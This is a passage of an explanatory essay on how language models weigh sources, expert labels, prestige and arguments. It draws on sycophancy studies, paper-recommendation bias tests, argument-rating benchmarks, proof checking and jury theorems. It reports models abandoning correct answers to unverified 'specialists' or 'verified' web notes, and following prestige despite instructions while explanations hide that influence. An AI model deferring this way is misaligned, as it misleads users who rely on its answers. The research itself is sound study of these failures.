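| Qwen3.5 | user | −10.8 points | −41.6 points |
| GPT-OSS | source | −77.5 points | +8.4 points |
| GPT-OSS | user | −9.4 points | −16.1 points |
| OLMo-3.1 | source | −64.3 points | −37.2 points |
| OLMo-3.1 | user | 0.0 points | −33.8 points |

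Removing the user direction did little to stop any of these models from following a wrong source. But in OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did. The two directions also point almost the same way in all three models, and Kumar and Chopra suggest that both mostly represent that somebody has endorsed an answer. The evidence therefore supports two mechanisms that overlap a good deal, in three of the five models whose internals the researchers could examine. The other two, OLMo-2 and Gemma-4, did not give usable results.

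AI companies train their models to be less sycophantic, but a model that has learned not to defer to its users may still defer to a web page that labels itself "verified", as GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 do. Anyone can add that label, so the page deserves little more trust than the user.

Gemini-3.1-Pro kept nearly all its correct answers, but the researchers could extract a usable answer from only 77% of its responses, compared with more than 90% for every other model. Keeping correct answers also doesn't show that it judges sources well, because a model that ignored every note would do equally well on this measure and would miss the notes that could correct its mistakes.

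### When changing an answer pays

Whether a model should reconsider after an expert disagrees depends on how many mistakes it fixes and how many correct answers it gives up. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, measured both. They used 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to contain the answer. A model answered once and then had to reconsider. In one version, it got no other opinion. In a second, they told it that another AI assistant had given the opposite answer. In a third, they also told it that this assistant specialized in the subject. The other assistant gave no reasons.

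Their rule for when changing answers helps takes only a few steps. Let *a* be the share of the model's first answers that are correct, *h* the share of those correct answers that it changes, and *b* the share of its wrong answers that it changes. On a yes-or-no question, changing a correct answer always makes it wrong and changing a wrong answer always makes it right. The model therefore loses *a* × *h* and gains (1 − *a*) × *b*:

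change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *b* − *a* × *h*

This is positive only if

*b* / *h* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

For a model that starts with 90% accuracy, the right-hand side is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the model has to change wrong answers at more than nine times the rate it changes correct ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it gets 900 right and 100 wrong. If it changes 5% of the correct answers, it loses 45 correct answers and has to fix more than 45 of its 100 mistakes to improve its accuracy. If it changes more than one in nine correct answers, it loses over 100, and even fixing every mistake would not make up for the loss. The requirement is stricter when there are more than two possible answers, because the model can replace one wrong answer with another.

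When the specialized assistant disagreed, only one of nine models met the requirement:

| Model | First accuracy | Correct answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Ratio | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 points |
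| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 points |
| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 points |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 points |
| Grok-4.5 | 90.0% | 7.1% | 16.0% | 2.3 | 9.0 | −4.8 points |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 89.8% | 4.4% | 13.0% | 2.9 | 8.8 | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 points |

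The last four models are newer and answered only 250 questions, with somewhat different prompts, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the other models' figures. Claude Opus 4.8's small gain comes from seven changed answers, four for the better and three for the worse.

Llama and Mistral changed many answers after an expert disagreed but lost little accuracy, because they were four to six times as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one. Even so, about 55% of the answers they changed had been correct, because they started with far more correct answers than wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 was about equally likely to change correct and wrong answers. How often a model changes its answers is therefore a poor measure of the harm.

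### What the expert label adds

Some of these losses come from disagreement alone. GPT-4o-mini changed 2.8% of its correct answers when told to think again, 10.0% when an anonymous assistant disagreed, and 16.9% when the disagreeing assistant was labelled a specialist. Compared with anonymous disagreement, the specialist label lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by another 5.2 points. The label made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 2.4 points higher with it.

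A bare contradiction is an unusual way to disagree, so Tang and Lin also ran a version in which the assistant gave a two-sentence argument. Only the sentence about specialization differed between the two labels. The label made GPT-4o-mini change its answer 4.8 points more often, Claude Sonnet 4 5.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash 4.4 points. Accuracy fell by 2.8 to 4.8 points, although only GPT-4o-mini's fall was statistically significant.

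The effect was smaller in the four newer models, which changed their answers 1.2 to 2.4 points more often under the specialist label. None of these results is conclusive alone, but all four point the same way, and their average is 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.3). Newer models are not always less sensitive, though. When the assistant gave no argument, the label made GPT-5.6-terra change its answer 6.8 points more often, about as large an effect as in GPT-4o-mini.

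Tang and Lin also varied how reliable the specialist sounded. They added either that the assistant "may be wrong" or that it had answered similar questions correctly before. The table gives the share of answers that each model changed:

| Model | Anonymous | Specialist | Specialist who "may be wrong" | Specialist with a good record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.0% | 7.4% | 2.2% | 8.2% |
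| GPT-5.6-terra | 6.8% | 13.6% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.4% | 7.8% | 1.4% | 8.8% |
| Grok-4.5 | 5.2% | 8.0% | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.4% | 9.0% |

All five models moved in the sensible direction, so they were not just responding to the word "specialized". Taken literally, "they may be wrong" adds nothing, because it is true of every expert and every anonymous assistant. Yet the phrase made four of the five models trust a specialist less than an anonymous assistant. A charitable explanation is that people tend to add the phrase when they have a particular reason for doubt. If models have learned this pattern, a careful expert who admits uncertainty could lose influence to a careless one who doesn't.

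The source in all these tests was another AI assistant. Models might respond differently to a human specialist. Tang and Lin note that models may give more or less weight to a source whose track record they have observed than to one whose authority is merely asserted.

### Telling a model to ignore status

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to judge the content alone. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*. They wrote 250 computer science research questions and, for each one, gave eight models ten papers to choose from. The models saw each paper's title and abstract along with signs of prestige: where it had appeared, how often it had been cited, where its authors worked and how much they were cited. The researchers then swapped these signs between prestigious and obscure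 papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged.

The models changed their recommendation in 39.2% of cases. The rate ranged from 22.4% for GPT-5.4 to 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. The two other leading commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, had rates close to GPT-5.4's. Papers from the most prestigious group received 52.1% of recommendations when shown with their own details and 32.5% when shown with borrowed ones.

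The 39.2% figure overstates the influence of prestige. Jinadu and colleagues ran the models at their ordinary settings, which include some randomness, so a model might have picked different papers if given the same list twice. Only 40.9% of the changed recommendations went to a more prestigious paper. In a milder manipulation, the researchers inflated the profiles of middling papers and left most of the list alone. This changed 21.7% of recommendations, and 68.2% of those changes favoured higher prestige. If the milder manipulation had no effect, randomness would explain about 22 of the 39 points, which leaves at least 17 or so for the swap.

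They also repeated the experiment with two instructions. The mild one told models to ignore the authors' fame, institutions and citations. The strong one also listed publication venues and told models to judge only the abstract:

| Instruction | Answers that mention prestige | Recommendations that change after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Mild | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Strong | 7.6% | 31.4% |

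The strong instruction cut mentions of prestige by 76%, but it cut the share of recommendations that changed by only 29%. Some of this gap comes from randomness, which no instruction can remove. In the milder manipulation, about 21% of recommendations changed whatever the instruction. If randomness caused all of those changes, the swap's own effect fell from about 22 percentage points to 10, or by 54%, which is still less than the fall in mentions. A person who checks a model's bias by reading its explanations would overestimate how well the instruction worked.

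The mild instruction had almost no effect overall, and the three leading commercial models changed their recommendations slightly more often under it, by 3.9 points on average. One possible reason is that it told models to ignore the authors' institution but didn't mention the venue. In a pilot study with three smaller models, venue had the strongest effect of the signals the researchers tested, and institution had almost none. Jinadu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

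A paper's venue and its author's reputation can be evidence about things the abstract leaves out, so using prestige is sometimes reasonable. But once the user has asked for a judgment on content alone, any influence prestige still has goes against the request, even if it leads to better papers.

Tang and Lin told models to change an answer only if the excerpt supported the change. This instruction is easier to defend than one that only forbids using status, because it points the model to better evidence. When the specialist gave no argument, the instruction cut the number of correct answers abandoned by three older models from 171 to 76. It helped much less when the specialist gave an argument. The rate at which Claude Sonnet 4 gave up correct answers fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, and the four newer models showed no clear change. A model that has just read a plausible argument about the excerpt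 may believe that the excerpt supports that argument.

Developers can also alter a model's internals directly. Kumar and Chopra removed an internal direction for authority from Qwen3.5, which reduced its agreement with wrong sources on trivia from 42.7% to 5.2%. The same method reduced GPT-OSS's agreement only from 59.9% to 44.0% and hardly affected Gemma-4's. The models did about as well as before on general knowledge and arithmetic tests. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the altered models could still learn from a source that was right, which is the main ability a user would lose if the change went too far.

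### When deference is a mistake

As with authors' names, showing that a title influences a model does not show that the influence is too large. Suppose that a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *a*, an expert does so with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one is right. The probability that only the expert is right is *q* × (1 − *a*), and the probability that only the model is right is *a* × (1 − *q*). The first is larger whenever *q* is greater than *a*. A model that is right 90% of the time and has no other information should therefore switch to the answer of an expert who is right 95% of the time, but keep its own answer against an expert who is right 85% of the time.

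This is the break-even rule in another form. The 95% expert disagrees with 95% of the model's wrong answers and 5% of its correct ones, a ratio of 19, which is above the required 9. The 85% expert's ratio is about 5.7, which is too low.

The specialist in Tang and Lin's main test had no such skill. It always contradicted the model, so it was right only when the model was wrong, on 10% to 17% of the questions, which is worse than a coin flip. The models had no way of knowing this, and somebody meeting a specialist for the first time would expect a far better record. Tang and Lin accept that an expert label can rationally change a belief, by an amount that depends on how reliable such sources are. The models can still be faulted because each question came with an excerpt meant to settle it, so the source's status should have mattered little.

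The physician in the experiment by Mammen and colleagues was right exactly half the time. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 92.4% after the physician's right answers and 18.7% after the wrong ones, which averages 55.6%, slightly better than the 54.3% it scored alone. If it responded the same way to physicians who were right 90% of the time, its accuracy would be about 85%, much better than alone but below the 90% it would get by copying them. With physicians who were right 40% of the time, its accuracy would be about 48%, worse than alone. The same behaviour would therefore be too trusting with the less accurate physicians and not trusting enough with the more accurate ones.

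Deferring to physicians may be a good habit that the experiment makes look bad, since a real physician would probably get much more than 50% of medical exam questions right. That doesn't justify deferring to the words "board-certified physician" in a prompt, because the model can't verify them. Suppose a genuine expert is right 95% of the time, but there is a 20% chance that the label is false and the source is guessing. The labelled source is then right 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86% of the time. A model with 90% accuracy should therefore keep its own answer, although it should switch if the label were certain to be true. If people deliberately use false labels to spread wrong answers, the model should keep its own answer even when the chance of a false label is smaller.

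The models' behavior is hardest to defend on the trivia questions. Kumar and Chopra counted only questions the models could already answer correctly, and only the note itself suggested that anyone had verified it. Grok-4.20 gave up seven in eight of these answers. That would be right only if such notes were extremely reliable, and a model that reads the open web has no basis for treating them as such.

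### What a better test would need

A test of whether a model defers appropriately would have to use sources of known accuracy and let the model learn how accurate they are. A researcher could show the model a source's answers to 50 earlier questions alongside the correct answers, and then ask about new questions. Guan's forecasting experiment showed that models can use such evidence. The researcher could also attach the titles "professor" and "student" to the same record. With 50 results to go on, the title should make little difference.

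The source should sometimes be right where the model is wrong. Kumar and Chopra recommend measuring how often a model rejects false claims and also how often it makes use of correct ones, since resisting every source is easy. Suppose that a model gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right alone, and that it meets one source with 95% accuracy and another with 60%:

| Policy | Accuracy with the 95% source | Accuracy with the 60% source |
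|---|---|---|
| Never defer | 80% | 80% |
| Always defer | 95% | 60% |
| Defer only to the better source | 95% | 80% |

A model could score well by never deferring if the test contained only the weaker source, or by always deferring if it contained only the stronger one.

A good model could do better than any policy in the table by considering how sure it is of each answer. If it is 99% sure, it should keep its answer even against the 95% source. If it is only 70% sure, it should switch, and can then be about 89% confident in the source's answer. To test this, researchers would have to record the model's confidence before it sees the source's answer, and ask some questions twice with nothing changed so they could subtract random changes.

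The answer to a question can depend on facts that only the source has. Exam questions and excerpts leave this out, although it is one of the main reasons to ask an expert. Suppose a user asks whether their father should take a drug. A cardiologist who has examined him may know that he fainted twice last winter, information the model lacks. If she says that he should not take the drug, the model should give her advice a lot of weight, even if it has read every published trial and knows more about them than she does.

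## Judging the reasoning instead of the person

A cardiologist who has examined a patient knows things that a model can't read anywhere. The blogger, by contrast, published her whole calculation about fainting. If it is correct, her lack of a medical degree doesn't seem like a reason to discount it.

### Argument and authority

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, argued for judging the reasoning instead of the person in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He imagines a famous geologist, Barry, and a fourteen-year-old delinquent, Charles, who each say something surprising about rocks without giving reasons. A listener gives Barry's statement a 90% probability and Charles's 10%. If both then present equally good, full technical cases with references that check out, Barry should have at most a minor advantage. Equal credentials don't cancel a difference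 in arguments in the same way. If David argues well for a claim about physics and Ernie argues badly for another, David's claim stays far more plausible after the listener learns that both men are physicists, or that both are clowns.

Yudkowsky explains the difference by how expert opinion becomes evidence. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts believe it because they have met those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, and a listener who already has the arguments doesn't need the sign:

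P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

In Yudkowsky's analogy, a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. If they learn that the sprinkler is on, they should raise it to 90%, and the fact that it is night then adds nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Statisticians call this conditional independence. The argument "screens off" the expert as the sprinkler screens off the night. This is nearly the reverse of the preemption view, on which the expert's statement replaces the listener's own reasons.

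### What the argument leaves out

The equation holds only if the listener has the whole argument and can judge it. Yudkowsky accepts that in practice nobody can ignore authority entirely. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence, and judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come only with thirty years of experience. He would give slightly more credence to a statement about probability theory from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. But when he found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, the algebra was enough to resolve the question, regardless of Jaynes's authority.

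Evidence that an argument leaves out can contradict it even when the reasoning on the page is perfect, so it can still matter who wrote it. Suppose the professor of cardiology had published the same calculation as the blogger, and there is a 30% chance that some other trial contradicts it. If such a trial existed, the professor would know of it 80% of the time and the blogger 10% of the time, and neither would have published if they knew. Given that they published, the chance that a contradicting trial exists is 8% for the professor and 28% for the blogger. A model can remove most of this difference by searching for such a trial. If its search would find a contradicting trial 90% of the time and it finds none, the chances drop to about 1% and 4%.

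An early commenter on the essay objected that people seldom publish their full case and often present only a small fraction of what convinced them. That seems right, so an expert's belief is still evidence of the reasons she left out. Yudkowsky agreed but replied that people tend to trust authority too much when they could partly evaluate the arguments themselves.

### How well the reader can check

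The premise that the reader can judge the argument is more doubtful. Yudkowsky includes it as a condition because the arguments are "just impressive noises" to a listener without the technical knowledge. Most readers are somewhere between that listener and a specialist.

Suppose that 80% of experts' arguments are sound and 40% of other people's, and that a reader classifies sound and unsound arguments correctly 60% of the time. The reader accepts a sound argument 60% of the time and an unsound one 40% of the time, so acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. An expert's argument starts at odds of 4 to 1 and rises to 6 to 1, or 86%. Another person's starts at 2 to 3 and rises to even odds, or 50%. The same calculation for other readers gives these probabilities that an argument is sound:

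| Reader's accuracy | Expert's argument, reader accepts it | Other person's argument, reader accepts it | Expert's argument, reader rejects it | Other person's argument, reader rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| 60% | 86% | 50% | 73% | 31% |
| 90% | 97% | 86% | 31% | 7% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 98.5% | 4% | 0.7% |

With these invented base rates, an argument that the reader accepts is more likely to be right if it comes from an expert. The difference is 36 percentage points for a reader who judges arguments with 60% accuracy, 11 points at 90% and about one point at 99%. A reader with less than about 71% accuracy should also trust an expert's argument that looks wrong over another person's argument that looks right. At 60% accuracy, for example, the expert's argument is 73% likely to be right and the other person's is 50% likely. Above the 71% threshold,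 the reader should trust the other person's argument more.

Readers rarely know which row of the table applies to them. A commenter who replied to Yudkowsky 17 years later thought that many people now trust authority too little. The commenter wrote that popular cranks argue well and that their audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical points. A partial check can also miss a single flaw that makes an argument fail. Another commenter gave the example of global warming, where so many observations matter that trying to check the evidence alone will work even worse than trying to pick the right authority.

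The table's figures also depend on readers spotting a crank's mistakes as often as anyone else's. A reader might accept 90% of sound arguments but also 60% of the unsound ones from a practised persuader. Acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, the same as for the reader with 60% accuracy. A model that does well on exam questions could likewise do badly on text written to mislead it. In Tang and Lin's experiment, telling models to rely on the excerpt protected them much less when the mistaken specialist gave a two-sentence argument.

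### Inferring competence from a debate

A reader who can't judge an argument may still learn something from how an expert argues. In what Goldman calls direct justification, a hearer comes to believe a conclusion after finding good reason to accept the premises and seeing that they support it. In indirect justification, the hearer watches two experts argue, infers from their performance which one knows more, and concludes that this expert is more likely to be right.

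Performance here means more than debating skill. Goldman describes a dispute in which one expert offers a rebuttal to all of her rival's evidence, while the rival offers none to hers. The listener can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but the pattern suggests that the first expert has more information or better methods. Anderson's example of the man who keeps repeating that there are no transitional fossils relies on the same inference.

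Goldman uses this to answer the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's trust in an expert is always partly blind because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman agrees that laypeople usually lack those reasons. But a layperson can have other grounds for thinking that the expert's reasons are good, or better than a rival's.

Suppose the professor replies that the patients on the new drug were older, which would explain the fainting. The blogger answers with a table showing the same doubling among patients aged 75 to 79 and among those over 80. A model can check the table against the trial data. The professor then objects that the doses of the two drugs weren't equivalent, and the blogger doesn't reply. If the model can't tell which doses are equivalent, the blogger's silence is its main evidence on that point and favours the professor.

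Fluent people can fake this kind of superiority. Goldman considers quick, smooth replies a weak sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned in 1998 that an expert's manner is least reliable where people pay a lot for it, as they do in lawsuits.

A written exchange hides hesitation and charm, but language models have made written replies easy to produce. Suppose a competent expert answers 95% of objections and an incompetent one 40%. An answer is then about 2.4 times as likely from the competent expert. If the incompetent one uses a language model to draft replies and answers 90%, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and a reply is almost no evidence of competence. Silence also becomes weaker evidence of incompetence, because it was 12 times as likely from the incompetent expert and is now only twice as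 likely. A model that reads such an exchange has to judge directly whether the replies are correct, which the indirect method was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What earlier models found convincing

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied how models chose between conflicting web pages. They collected real paragraphs on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. A model saw one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and had to answer from the text alone. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these contests in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported. The models included GPT-4, Llama 2 and an early version of Claude.

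Relevance to the question mattered most. Putting "The following text is about the question" and the question at the top of a page raised its win rate substantially, although this added no evidence. Changes suggested by research on human readers, such as adding scientific references or making the text sound more confident, tended to have no effect or to lower the win rate.

The models may not have been wrong to ignore the references, since adding a reference to a finished paragraph doesn't improve its reasoning and the models couldn't look it up. The effect of the added heading is harder to excuse. Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing single paragraphs were from 1 to 5, and the ratings were only weakly related to which paragraphs won. Asking those models what had persuaded them would therefore not have revealed much.

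Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested something closer to judging an argument. They gave two OpenAI models school mathematics problems with a worked solution that was either correct or reached the right answer by faulty steps. GPT-3.5's average stated confidence barely changed, from 99.8% after the correct solutions to 98.8% after the faulty ones. GPT-4o's fell from 99.1% to 83.0%, below the 92.4% it stated with no solution.

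Kim and colleagues' conclusion that models handle such evidence poorly is fair across their other measures and subjects, but GPT-4o did mark down the faulty reasoning on these problems. Its accuracy also fits this. It got 97% right with a correct solution, 54% with a faulty solution that reached the right answer, and 24% with no solution, so it often did not copy the right answer when the reasoning was faulty.

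### Arguments on questions that nobody has settled

Researchers can score a model on mathematics problems by checking its answers against known ones. Many expert disputes have no known answer, but people who know the field can often still agree that one argument is better than another. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of how well a model can tell better arguments from worse ones in subjects such as philosophy and forecasts about AI, where practical feedback is lacking.

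The main test uses short texts that defend a position on topics such as decision theory, ethics and politics, along with critiques of those texts. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), experts rated each critique on how central the attacked point was to the position, how successfully the critique attacked it, whether its claims were correct, how clear it was and how much of it was beside the point. A critique can score well on some of these and badly on others. An objection that the blogger had misspelled the drug's name, for example, would be clear and correct but would not affect her sum. Showing that she had swapped the two drugs' columns would refute her.

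The test contains 1,461 arguments and 2,140 expert ratings, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts'. More capable models generally score better, according to *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, so skill at judging arguments seems to improve along with other abilities.

Training on the ratings also helps. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers trained a model to rate critiques without writing out any reasoning, and its ratings of new critiques moved closer to the experts'. Most of the improvement came from recognizing poor critiques, many of which other models had written. The trained model kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it had not just learned to recognize a style. This matters because a model searching the web will increasingly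 find bad arguments in fluent prose. The training helped less with the harder task of telling a good argument from a slightly better one.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on a task of that harder kind. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Models were tested on 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and had to pick the one that researcher preferred.

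Scores from other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with the first one, matched the preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With only 92 pairs, Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, and the real uncertainty is larger because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. The evidence that the researchers outperform Fable 5 is therefore stronger than the evidence that Fable 5 outperforms guessing.

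Newer models did not reliably do better. Baig and colleagues tested models released from late 2025 to mid-2026, and several that came out after Fable 5, including Claude Opus 5, scored close to chance.

One cause of the failures resembles what Wan and colleagues found. The proposals answered short prompts about a research problem, and the instructions told both humans and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models did anyway. When both proposals came from the same prompt, 42% of the models' written justifications were based on the prompt, compared with 5% when the prompts differed. Hiding the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points, though this test covered only 18 pairs. Reversing the order of the proposals could also shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Thinking longer helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60%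 at its highest.

The test measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. The experts agreed with each other much less before the filtering. When Baig and colleagues compared researchers' first scores for proposals from the same prompt, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences held with strong confidence after discussion. The 77% figure describes cases that the researchers found clear.

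Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of earlier work. A model could help with both by pointing to the passage or the paper. But reading the proposal more carefully would not resolve the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new situations, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

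A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More time might raise both figures, so the test is better evidence about quick judgments than about what people or models can do at their best.

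A reader should start to trust its own verdict over a credential when it can tell sound arguments from unsound ones 71% of the time. If Fable 5 and the researchers did this as accurately as they chose the better of two proposals, Fable 5 would be below that threshold, at 60%, and the researchers would be above it. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that on questions of this type, a model should be slow to dismiss a specialist whose reasoning it finds unconvincing.

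### When results come back

Models do much better when they can test an idea. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model received a fixed research problem in AI and decided which experiments to run. A separate program wrote the code and reported the results, which the model used to plan the next experiment. On eight such problems, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, outperformed the best human attempts. It used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much to reach the same score.

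In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared new AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. They found a similar split, with the models designing better studies but mostly failing to pick better questions.

How much weight the model gives a credential should therefore depend on what it can test itself. In the drug dispute, it can rerun the blogger's comparison with a different age limit, or leave out one hospital at a time and check whether the doubling remains. If the professor says that the result depends on a single hospital, the model can check that without considering her title. But if she says that the trial should have counted broken hips instead of fainting, she is judging which question matters, and her years with elderly patients are better evidence than the model's impression of her argument.

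### Proofs that a computer checks

Some mathematical arguments meet Yudkowsky's conditions almost perfectly. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. No step depends on intuition, and no counterevidence can turn up later, because a valid proof holds whatever else is true. Once a proof passes, it makes no practical difference whether its author is a famous mathematician, a schoolchild or a machine. Even if only one in 1,000 of an author's proofs were sound, and the checker wrongly accepted one unsound proof in a million, a proof that passed would have about a 99.9% chance of being sound.

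On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Outsiders had no track record by which to judge the model, and too many papers arrived at once for specialists to read them quickly. About 45% of the papers, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026). For the other 400 or so, a reader had to follow the argument or rely on OpenAI.

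If the company withdrew three of the unchecked papers the next day over a sign error, readers still wouldn't know how many mistakes the rest contain. They also shouldn't accept an unchecked proof just because many others from the same source are correct. A single wrong sign can ruin an otherwise excellent proof, and a tired human reader can easily miss it.

A checker would catch a wrong sign in a step of the proof but not in the statement of the theorem, so it would accept a valid proof of something nobody meant to claim. A formula that looks right on paper can mean something else in the code. Lean, for example, treats 3 minus 5 as 0 if the author has declared the numbers to be natural numbers, which have no negatives. An author may also include assumptions that contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the checker will accept the proof even though the theorem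 applies to nothing.

People therefore still have to compare the formal statement, and every definition it uses, with the problem they wanted to solve. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, which may run to thousands of lines. A model can help by translating the formal statement back into ordinary language without seeing the original problem, so that a mathematician can compare the translation with the original. But a reader who doesn't know the field has to trust whoever makes that comparison. When a number theorist vouches that 20 lines of code express a famous conjecture, the reader is relying on testimony again, and her knowledge of number theory is a good reason to believe her.

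## How much weight agreement among experts deserves

If five number theorists vouch for those 20 lines of code, a reader has more reason to accept the code than if only one does. How much more depends on how the five came to speak up and whether each read the code. Goldman lists agreement among experts as evidence a layperson can use. Mayo-Wilson reports that some philosophers go further and think a non-specialist who knows nothing else should "go by the numbers" and adopt the opinion of most experts in the field. Readers can seldom do this from a news story, because few stories report how many experts hold each opinion.

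### What one quote shows about a field

Suppose 5% of cardiologists think the blood-pressure drug is dangerous for the elderly. A reporter who calls 100 cardiologists at random has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one who thinks so, because the chance that none of them does is 0.95 to the power of 100, or 0.6%. If half of all cardiologists thought the drug dangerous, the reporter would be practically certain to find one. A quote from such a cardiologist is almost equally likely in both cases, with a likelihood ratio of 1.006, so a reader learns almost nothing from it about how common the opinion is. If the reporter had called one cardiologist at random and printed whatever she said, a warning would have been ten times as likely if 50% of cardiologists held that opinion as if 5% did.

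If a model with a search tool looks for cardiologists who oppose a drug, it will find some, however few there are. Petition organizers can likewise find signers for a view that few experts hold. The Oregon Petition, which denies that there is convincing evidence of catastrophic man-made warming, has more than 31,000 signatures from Americans with science degrees. Millions of Americans have such degrees and few of them study the climate, so the signatures show very little about what climate scientists think.

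A critic whom a reporter went looking for can still be worth hearing if she offers facts that a model can check.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for trusting a majority goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies when a group votes on a yes-or-no question, each voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above 50%, and the voters' mistakes are independent. The majority of an odd-sized group is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its probability of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right 2% of the time.

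Suppose experts judge a claim independently, and each is right 60% of the time whether the claim is true or false. A vote for the claim then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a vote against it cancels one vote in favour, so only the margin affects the result. A vote of 55 to 45 has a ratio of 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58, and should raise an even chance to 98%, exactly as a vote of 10 to 0 would. Few people would trust a 55-to-45 vote of cardiologists that much, and they would be right not to, because cardiologists don't judge independently. They read the same trials, follow the same guidelines and often trained under the same people.

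Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, cites a model by Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2004) in which jurors vote based on a shared body of evidence. In this model, adding jurors no longer makes the group almost certain to be right. Suppose every cardiologist relies on the same trial of a drug, which has a 10% chance of pointing to the wrong answer, and each has a 70% chance of reading it correctly. The majority of a large enough group will almost always read the trial correctly, but will still be wrong about the drug about 10% of the time.

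### Followers who add nothing

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers who agree with the guru give an outsider no more reason to believe him than his own word did. When two experts, X and Y, both endorse a claim, their joint likelihood ratio is the product of two fractions:

[P(X endorses | true) / P(X endorses | false)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses, true) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, false)]

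If Y is a slavish follower of X, Y endorses everything X endorses. Both probabilities in Y's fraction are therefore 1, and the joint ratio is the same as X's alone. Someone who repeats 80% of X's claims, regardless of whether they are true, also contributes a fraction of 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A slavish follower is exactly as accurate as X, so accuracy alone doesn't make a second opinion count.

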